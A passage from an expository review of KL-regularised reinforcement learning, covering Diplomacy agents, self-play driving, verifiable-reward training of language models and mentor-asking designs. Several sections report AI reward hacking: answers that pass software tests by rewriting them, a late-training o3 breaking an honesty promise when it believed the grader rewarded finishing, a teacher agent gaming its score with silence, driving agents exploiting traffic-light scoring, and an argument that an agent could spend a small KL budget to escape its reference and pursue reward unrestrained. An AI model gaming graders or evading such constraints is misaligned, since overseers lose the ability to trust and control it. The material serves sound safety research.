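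The penalty can also mislead an agent if the model of the demonstrators is overconfident. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks fitted to expert demonstrations became more certain of their predictions in situations far from any demonstration. Often, the agent's policy and the model of the demonstrators are both bell curves. The penalty for a given gap between their average actions then grows with the inverse square of the model's standard deviation, so cutting that deviation to a tenth makes the penalty a hundred times as large. This pulls the agent strongly toward a bad guess about the expert. Rudner and colleagues fixed the problem with a model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and their agents then learned much better on simulated walking and hand-control tasks.

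### Why self-play fails in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit as well as its owner's, and players can hardly win without cooperating, though only one can win. Bakhtin and colleagues studied the no-press version, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

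Self-play works so well in chess and Go because one player's gain is the other's loss. There, sound self-play methods approach a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent, so the program doesn't need to know its opponent's habits. This guarantee disappears once players have to cooperate, because there can be many equally workable conventions and people use only some of them. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, since agents that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not develop English, however long they trained.

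DORA, an earlier agent, learned Diplomacy from scratch by self-play and became superhuman at a two-player version, but it played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. Starting from a network trained on human games was not enough to fix this, because the agents drifted away from human play during training unless something held them near it.

### Planning with a penalty

The solution was to keep the penalty in place while the agent plans. A network first learns to imitate human games, which gives a fixed reference τ, called the anchor. During planning, each player i in the simulation tries to maximize

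$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\tau_i),$$

where u is the expected score, π<sub>i</sub> is that player's policy, π<sub>−i</sub> stands for everyone else's policies and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program repeatedly samples moves for all seven players, updates the average value Q of each move against what the others did, and adjusts the policies. After many rounds the probability of a move approaches a value proportional to

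$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people attack in some position 90 percent of the time and support a neighbor 10 percent of the time, but supporting is worth two percentage points more in expected score. The chance that the planner chooses to support depends on λ:

| Penalty strength (λ) | Chance of supporting |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

A strong penalty keeps the agent close to imitation, while a weak one lets it take almost any improvement. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues had shown earlier in 2022 that planning this way can predict human moves at least as well as plain imitation while playing much better. Imitators of human games tend to play worse than the people they copy, so a little planning can make them both stronger and more like human players.

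Bakhtin and colleagues went further by drawing λ at random for each player in each round of planning, so the agent prepares for a mixture of people, some who follow human habits closely and others who mostly go for the best result. It considers up to 30 likely moves for each player. On every turn but the first, it then chooses its own move with λ set to only 0.0001, because the other players don't know what kind of player it is. They also used this planning in self-play, so the agent learned how much a position is worth if the game continues among strong players who behave like people.

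The resulting agent, Diplodocus, therefore uses the penalty more to predict other people than to limit its own moves. At λ = 0.0001, a move that people choose once in a million times becomes as likely as their usual one if it is on the list of 30 and raises the expected score by 0.14 percentage points. The penalty helps the agent play well, but it gives almost no protection against a rare and harmful act that scores slightly better.

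### The tournament

The researchers tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The seven scores in each game add up to 100 percent, so the average score is 14.3 percent.

| Agent | Training | Average score among people | Average score among programs | Rank in the tournament |
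|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, stronger penalty | 27% | 28% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker penalty | 26% | 29% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to pure imitators | 23% | 18% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, human or machine, who played at least five games. Three expert players also judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

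Each agent played only 50 games, so the scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points. Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three times the standard error of that difference, but its four-point lead over BRBot is within one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The contractor running the event also ended many of the first 80 games too early.

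Nothing in BRBot's training required it to behave like people, so its result shows how much an agent can gain just from a model of them. The full method's advantage is clearer in the games among programs. BRBot had trained against imitators that blunder more than people do, whereas Diplodocus had also trained to face strong opponents.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same approach to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The researchers again kept the human anchor fixed throughout training so that the agent would not drift from human conventions.

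### Driving with half an hour of human data

Driving also depends on what other people expect. In 2025 Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a system called GIGAFLOW entirely by self-play, with no human driving data. It covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometers in ten days and learned to drive cautiously and naturally. The developers still supplied human knowledge through the score used in training, which had nine separately tuned parts, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). They also varied the weights on those parts during training so the system met many driving styles.

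This variety seems to matter more than the amount of practice. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that planners trained through self-play for 100 billion steps without such variation still showed a gap between their driving among copies of themselves and their driving in other simulated traffic.

Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky tried a penalty toward human driving in 2024. It improved coordination with recorded human drivers, but their slow simulator limited them to 140 million steps of experience. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large model of human driving as the anchor. The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues then asked how little human data would be enough. Their agent got one point for reaching its destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. It practiced for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a penalty toward an imitator trained on a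 small sample of human driving. They tested it in 10,000 simulated scenes where the other road users followed recorded human paths:

| Method | Human data | Collisions where the agent was at fault | Left the road | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
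| Imitation with further tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The penalized agents did much better than the imitators that were their anchors. But they left the road about twice as often as the agents trained by self-play alone, so with half an hour of data the share of trips completed safely hardly changed. The penalty mostly changed how the agents failed. In the comparison of the best agents, the share of collisions in which a car's speed changed by more than 15 miles an hour fell from 23 percent to 2 percent. The penalized agents kept a greater distance and yielded at intersections, and their trips took 6.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8.

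An example suggests why a small amount of human data can help. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can move to its own left or right. Both conventions work equally well in self-play, so an agent that trains only with copies of itself may learn to move left. If 99 percent of people move right, it will collide with 99 percent of the people it meets, and more self-play won't help. Even a slight penalty for departing from human behavior would settle the choice, and a few recordings would show which side people choose.

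A safety guarantee needs a different kind of closeness from the one that helped here. Cornelisse and colleagues measured divergence as KL(τ‖π), which is large when the agent seldom does what people often do, instead of the usual KL(π‖τ). If an agent spends a tenth of its time on a maneuver no person has ever tried and otherwise drives exactly like a person, the divergence behind its penalty is only 0.11 nats, while the usual measure would be infinite. An agent trained with this kind of penalty can therefore learn human conventions without being kept from doing something new and dangerous.

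Some developers think keeping an agent close to human driving in any way restricts it. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that penalties for departing from human driving hold the agent near the recorded trips and keep self-play from exploring further. *SHRED* (2026) trains simulated cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without any demonstrations. The evidence on both sides comes mostly from simulation. The recorded drivers in Cornelisse and colleagues' main test couldn't react to the agent, and the agent's at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent in the 200 hardest scenes. Most earlier self-play drivers also received ready-made lists of nearby objects, although *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the method to camera-like images.

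### How far games generalize

Departing from human behavior helped most in Go, where AlphaGo Zero could simulate any move exactly and winning was all anyone wanted from it. When it tried a bad strategy, the only harm was a lost practice game. Few tasks outside games meet all three conditions, though proving theorems comes close when a computer checks each proof.

Driving shows how quickly the advantage weakens when the score only approximates good driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a detailed map of a real city. Their agents learned to exploit the scoring at traffic lights, and the score gave them no reason to stop at stop signs. An agent that had stayed close to human driving would probably have stopped at stop signs even if the score omitted them.

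Some laboratory tasks resemble Go and others resemble driving. The laws of biology are as fixed as the rules of Go, and a protocol doesn't have to be conventional to work, so a better one may be far from anything the staff have done. But nobody can simulate cells exactly, a trial takes weeks, and a bad one can hurt someone. Handing work over to the staff is more like driving, because safety depends on what other people expect. If Ana expects contaminated flasks on the bottom shelf, an AI that adopts a better system without telling her makes the laboratory more dangerous.

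## Reinforcement learning in language models: sharpening the base model or going beyond it

A math problem with a known answer is more like Go than like driving, because a computer can check the result and a wrong attempt hurts nobody. Developers train language models on large numbers of such problems, starting from a base model that has only learned to predict text. The base model is therefore the demonstrator in this kind of training. Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches a model anything its base model couldn't already do.

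### How the training works

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A program then awards one point if the answer matches the known solution or, for code, passes a set of tests, and no points otherwise.

Most of the studies discussed here used a version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and each answer gets an *advantage*

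$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is its own score, r̄ is the group's average and σ<sub>r</sub> is the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

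Developers can add a KL penalty that pulls the model back toward its base. As *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) sets out, the best policy then has the same form as the Diplomacy planner's. With π<sub>0</sub> for the base model and β for the strength of the penalty, the probability of answer y to problem x is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

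Every right answer becomes e<sup>1/β</sup> times as likely relative to any wrong answer. Right answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the base model, and so do wrong answers.

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries. The solution will appear in 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63 percent, of batches of 1,000 answers. A penalty of β = 0.145 lets training raise the success rate to one half, at a cost of

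$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999}=2.8\text{ nats}.$$

After reinforcement learning, someone who needed about 1,000 attempts to get a solution from the base model needs about two, though the base model could have written every one of the answers. Making the model succeed nearly always would require a divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model. The square-root limit on the gain from a given divergence applies to training as well as selection, but here a few nats are enough to raise the success rate from almost zero to one half.

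Training also makes bad answers more likely, by just as much, if they pass the check. If the laboratory trains an AI to write software, one answer in a million might pass the tests by rewriting them. Training that makes passing answers 500 times as likely raises this to one in 2,000. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the general pattern in a small simulated policy. Traits that correlate with the reward become more common even though the reward doesn't depend on them, but a trait can't spread if no possible answer shows it.

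### Counting the problems a model can solve

Researchers test whether training adds new abilities by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, and researchers average this over all the problems in a test.

A model can improve on its first attempt while solving fewer problems overall, as in this invented example:

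| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

A high pass@k shows that a model can produce correct answers, but people can use them only if they can tell which of the k answers is correct. A model can also score well by luck. If it guesses at random on a question with ten options, it will almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 256 attempts.

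Failure is harder to interpret. If a model fails 256 times in a row, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its chance of success on each try is below about 1.2 percent. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average would still fail all 256 about 97 percent of the time.

### Base models ahead at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after this training. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The tests allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percent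 ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a trained model solved 19, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those.

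Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the base model had solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25. A program also can't easily pass a full set of tests by luck.

They concluded that the training makes existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. They argue that this is because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a model can't discover much by trying things at random. Instead, it samples answers that are likely under its base model, so training can reinforce only those answers.

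The evidence that training failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve is stronger than the evidence that training narrowed that range. When the researchers compared six training algorithms on the 821 test problems, models trained with three of the algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts per problem. The most direct evidence that the trained model stayed close to the base model is that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

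### Solving what the base model never solved

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making existing skills more reliable can create new abilities. They invented four systems of symbolic arithmetic so that no model could have memorized the answers. In one system, each letter stands for a number, so combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

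Before training, each model failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6 percent of these at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 percent. Such large gains are possible because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time completes five steps with probability 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 0.24 percent. Raising the success rate at each step to 70 percent raises the chance of completing all five to 17 percent.

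But with a 0.24 percent chance of success per attempt, 1,024 attempts would include at least one success 92 percent of the time. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a new ability. Wang and colleagues count an ability as new if the base model doesn't show it in 128 attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues count it as old if the base model shows it within a realistic number of attempts.

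This difference in definition matters a lot on long tasks. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, one wrong step ruins the result, and errors are independent. A base model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete the proof about once in 10<sup>46</sup> attempts, so no test of the base model would detect the ability. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99.9 percent, the model succeeds 37 percent of the time. Yet the trained model differs from the base model by only 0.1 nats per step, and the base model already usually gets each step right.

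Like selecting at each decision, this counts against premise 2 of the cap argument. But the divergence over the whole proof is about 100 nats, so a limit on total divergence tight enough to offer any protection would have ruled out the proof.

Wang and colleagues' tasks suit this explanation unusually well because they combine separate steps that the researchers had trained the models on directly. The researchers also found that the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had mastered, because the training maximizes the average score, which can rise when one skill improves and another declines.

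Evidence from less artificial tasks suggests that some of the gain has little to do with better reasoning. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) studied models that answer questions by searching for information, where reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. It split the work into reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search queries and extracting the final answer, then tested all 16 ways of assigning these parts to the trained or untrained model. Better queries never accounted for more than 15 percent of the gain. In larger models, and in models that already gave well-formatted answers, extracting the final answer accounted for more of the gain and reasoning for less.

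### Adding a few demonstrations

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, only 0.8 percent of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer for GRPO to learn from. If it never solves the problem, training on that problem won't help, though training on other problems might.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tackled this by showing the model how to solve a few of the problems it was failing. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find those at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability. They trained it on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model, then used ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The table gives average pass@256 on three mathematics tests:

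| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | With teacher's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, the new method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely, lowering the Llama model's score by 15 points and raising Qwen3-8B's by 14. So whether it narrows a model's range seems to depend heavily on the model.

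Some of these gains may come from better formatting or from finishing within a length limit. Before this training, the DeepSeek model solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 16.7 percent within 256 attempts, even though it had already learned from a strong reasoning model.

The teacher's solutions are new demonstrations, so this experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can go beyond the base model. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its own base at every k. Cai and colleagues add that only a few demonstrations may be needed. For safety, the reference becomes the base model plus the teacher, so anyone relying on it has to trust both.

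### Whether longer training changes the answer

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that training first narrows a model's range and can later widen it. They analyze how a model's preference for each possible next token v changes during training. The expected change is proportional to

$$\pi(v)\,\big[\hat A(v)-\bar A\big],$$

where π(v) is the token's current probability, Â(v) is its advantage and Ā is the average advantage of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Because of the first factor, rare tokens barely change at the start, however good they are. Common tokens that earn a reward grow quickly instead. As such a token approaches certainty, the average approaches that token's own advantage and its growth slows. If the model then happens to try a rare token that earns more, that token has the higher advantage and begins to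 displace the common one.

The second stage requires the rare token to get a higher reward than the common one. Under pass/fail scoring, both get one point if they lead to a correct answer, and a model that always succeeds has nothing more to learn. Yao and colleagues reply that correction factors in the training algorithm make some positive rewards larger than others. But the larger rewards don't necessarily go to the better idea, so the theory is a weak reason to expect discoveries on problems a model already solves.

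They also tested a variant that learns only from below-average answers. Pushing down bad answers spreads probability over all the alternatives, which keeps the model's output more varied. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems and measured pass@256:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.7% | 46.7% | 100% |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 46.7% | 90.6% |
| Learning only from below-average answers | 73.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

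Ordinary GRPO solved more problems than the base model on one contest and the same number on the next. The variant's 20-point lead on AIME 2025 is six problems out of 30. MMLU-Pro's academic questions are multiple choice, so guessing accounts for much of the base model's perfect score. GRPO may have scored lower there only because it kept choosing the same wrong answer to a question.

The main evidence that long training widens a model's range comes from ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. According to Yao and colleagues, Liu's group argues that earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps, before models could develop new ways of reasoning, and that models explore new kinds of solutions when training continues. Yue and colleagues' longest controlled run had 450 steps, and they leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. Their results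 come from short training of fairly small models, so they don't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general.

### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

Cohen and colleagues described the KL penalty as standard in 2024, but several recipes for training on checkable answers have since dropped it. Yue and colleagues left it out of their comparison of algorithms to avoid constraining what the model learned, as two 2025 recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero, had done. Wang and colleagues tracked the divergence in 2026 but didn't penalize it. Yao and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep training stable, and cite work in which removing it did no harm when other settings were well tuned.

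The case for a penalty is also weaker when a program checks the answers. A learned reward model can give high scores to strange text that people would reject, so staying near the base model helps keep the reward model's scores meaningful. A program that compares a number with the known answer is much harder to fool, and one that checks formal proofs is harder still. Software tests are easier to fool than either, because a model may pass them without solving the task.

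Keeping the penalty may not preserve a model's range either. In one experiment by Yue and colleagues, a penalty with β = 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower than with no penalty. This penalty was so weak that, if training reached the optimum in the formula above, it would multiply the odds of a right answer by e<sup>1000</sup>. So the experiment doesn't show how much performance a model would lose under a penalty strong enough to make it safer.

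ProRL instead periodically replaced the reference with a more recent version of the model. The penalty for moving away from a fixed reference grows with distance, so replacing the reference lets the model keep changing during long training. But the penalty then measures only the distance from the latest reference. Suppose a kind of answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model, one in 1,000 at the first reset, and nearly one by the end of the next stage. The final model is 6.9 nats from its current reference and 13.8 nats from the original. With enough resets, the total distance from the original has no limit, even if each stage allows only a small move.

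Even without a penalty for moving away from its base model, a model trained with reinforcement learning may stay fairly close to it, because it learns only from answers it produces. But this doesn't guarantee a limit on how far it moves, and small changes can build up as each round of training changes what the model samples in the next.

### Learning what the grader wants

Build-up of this kind could lead a model to prioritize its score over the task. Suppose that in 10 percent of its answers a model tries to work out what the grader checks, and that these answers succeed 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the rest. If each round of training kept only the successful answers, the habit would appear in 14 percent of answers after one round, 46 percent after five and over 85 percent after ten, although no single round would add more than about 10 percentage points.

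*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something like this happens in practice. A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping the user. To distinguish them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy's stated the reverse. Any difference in the copies' behavior then shows whether the grader's or the leadership's preferences matter more to the model.

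They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
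| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and rarely otherwise. The researchers also tested harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided more often with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

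The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that it did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking, or reasoning about how to earn the reward, more likely. Variety might matter because it limits how often any narrow trick is reinforced. If 10,000 training tasks all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are split evenly across 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced 10,000 times.

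In the toy model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out much rarer. If real training works this way, a bad habit being rare in the base model offers little protection. But variety also favors useful general skills, such as arithmetic and checking one's own work, so the theory alone doesn't show that varied training makes a model worse overall.

Testing these arguments requires measurement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

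Højmark and colleagues compare two retrained copies of the same version of o3, and van der Weij and colleagues' framework tracks how common a trait becomes. Neither measures distance from the base model. Measuring the KL divergence on ordinary training tasks might not have revealed the problem anyway, because as long as the grader rewards honesty, a model that is honest for the sake of the reward can give exactly the same answers as one that is honest regardless. The divergence between them on those tasks can therefore be zero.

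## Departures guarded by asking a human

Suppose the laboratory's unused instrument has two buttons. One would double the yield of every later experiment, and the other would release a mold that permanently ruins every culture in the building. Nobody has ever pressed either, and the records don't show which is which. An AI could press one and take an even chance of ruining the cultures, or leave both alone and give up the higher yield.

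Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call a choice like this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their version, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. More computing power doesn't help, because the evidence is the same whichever action is the good one, so any rule that does well in one case does badly in the other.

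Most reinforcement learning theory assumes either that no mistake is permanent or that someone resets the environment after each attempt. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms built on these assumptions explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in Go, where the program can start a new game, but in a laboratory it could cause a fire that does permanent damage.

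One question to someone who knows the instrument would settle the matter. Several designs therefore let the AI hand a decision to a *mentor*, a demonstrator it can ask while it is running, but it is hard for the AI to know when to ask.

### Why closeness to a model of the staff is not enough

Asking may still be necessary under a limit on KL divergence, because the limit keeps the AI close to a model of the staff. The staff would never press an unlabeled button, but Cohen and colleagues prove that in new situations even an ideal model gives some probability to acts the staff would never take. This ideal model starts with every hypothesis about the staff that a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, and then shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predict the records well.

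Every hypothesis about Ana has a twin that predicts the same behavior until some event that has never happened, such as the first time anyone switches on the instrument. From then on, the twin predicts that she will do whatever earns the highest score. The twin starts with less weight because it needs a longer program, but the two make identical predictions until the event, so data from before the event can't favor either one. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the twins together always hold at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the total weight. An agent that waits for the event and then acts as the twins predict is therefore at most Δ ln 2 nats from the model.

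If the extra instructions took 20 bits, the penalty would be 13.9 nats. The agent would incur it only once and could then pursue its score without restraint for the rest of the run. Instructions for finding high-scoring plans would actually take more than 20 bits, but their length doesn't depend on how safe the staff are or how many years of records the model has seen.

More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and this process is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

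No computer can run the predictor in this proof, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in a language model. They trained an agent based on the open model Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the base model played the student. The score was how positive the student's replies sounded. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but later ones used little because the base model by then gave silence a high probability. In paired comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose conversations with the base model as teacher over those with the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time, and over those with a 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time.

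With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. The experiment supports the claim that simple, strange behavior can use little of a KL budget. It doesn't test whether the highest-scoring behavior is usually simple, which the theoretical argument also requires.

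### Taking the lowest estimate and asking otherwise

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the reference with an imitator from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator considers all the plausible models of its demonstrator and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

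| | Repeat the test | Change the protocol | Use the new instrument | Ask Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model of Ana | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Another model of Ana | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Average of the two | 85% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Lowest estimates | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

An agent held close to the average of the estimates could amplify the 2.5 percent chance of using the instrument. The lowest estimate of that chance is zero, so an agent held close to the lowest estimates can't use the instrument under any finite KL budget. If one of the plausible models of Ana is correct, the lowest estimate for an action never exceeds her true probability of taking it. Any agent close to the lowest estimates is then at least as close to Ana, which an ordinary learned reference can't guarantee.

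Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of how the travel agent chooses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, each with roughly 12,300 client requests, it asked for help about 487 times per run and never lost a client.

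The proven limits are far weaker. The theorem bounds the sum, over all steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound for the toy problem is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>. The sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of 32,768 steps, so the bound rules out nothing.

Nobody has found a practical way to compute the lowest estimates for a system as complex as a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate them, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility.

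*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that computers can run. It takes several models and assumes that a certain number of them are safe, but not which ones. In each round, it draws a candidate answer from a random model and compares the probabilities that all the models give that answer. Suppose two of three models are assumed safe, and the three give a candidate probabilities of 30, 0.2 and 0.1 percent. The two lowest average 0.15 percent and all three average 10.1 percent, so the method keeps the candidate with a probability of 0.15/10.1, or about 1.5 percent. If it has kept nothing after a set number of rounds, it gives no answer, and a laboratory could then pass the question to a person.

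The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the safest models, so R has the same role as 1/q in a quantilizer. The method works well only if the safe models often agree. If it keeps a candidate in one round out of a hundred, then after 100 rounds it will still have no answer 37 percent of the time, and the bound on risk will have grown a hundredfold. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The method also imposes a ceiling, because it may discard an answer better than all the others if only one model would give it. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one.

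Asking a human only when models disagree also misses the errors the models share. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested groups of language models on medical questions and measured how well their final agreement separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement scored 0.512. A measure based on how the models had reached their consensus scored 0.696, but it would still miss many confident mistakes.

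### Planning for the worst plausible world

An imitator that asks for help has no goal of its own, so it doesn't try to improve on Ana. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* tries to earn reward. It keeps many models of how the world might work. If it is "95 percent pessimistic", it considers only the most plausible models that together hold 95 percent of its belief. It judges each plan by the reward the plan would earn under the worst of those models for that plan, then chooses the plan with the highest result.

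To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, with more plausible models more likely to be drawn. If the mentor would beat the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin under those models, she chooses the next action. She also chooses it if every plan could turn out to be worthless.

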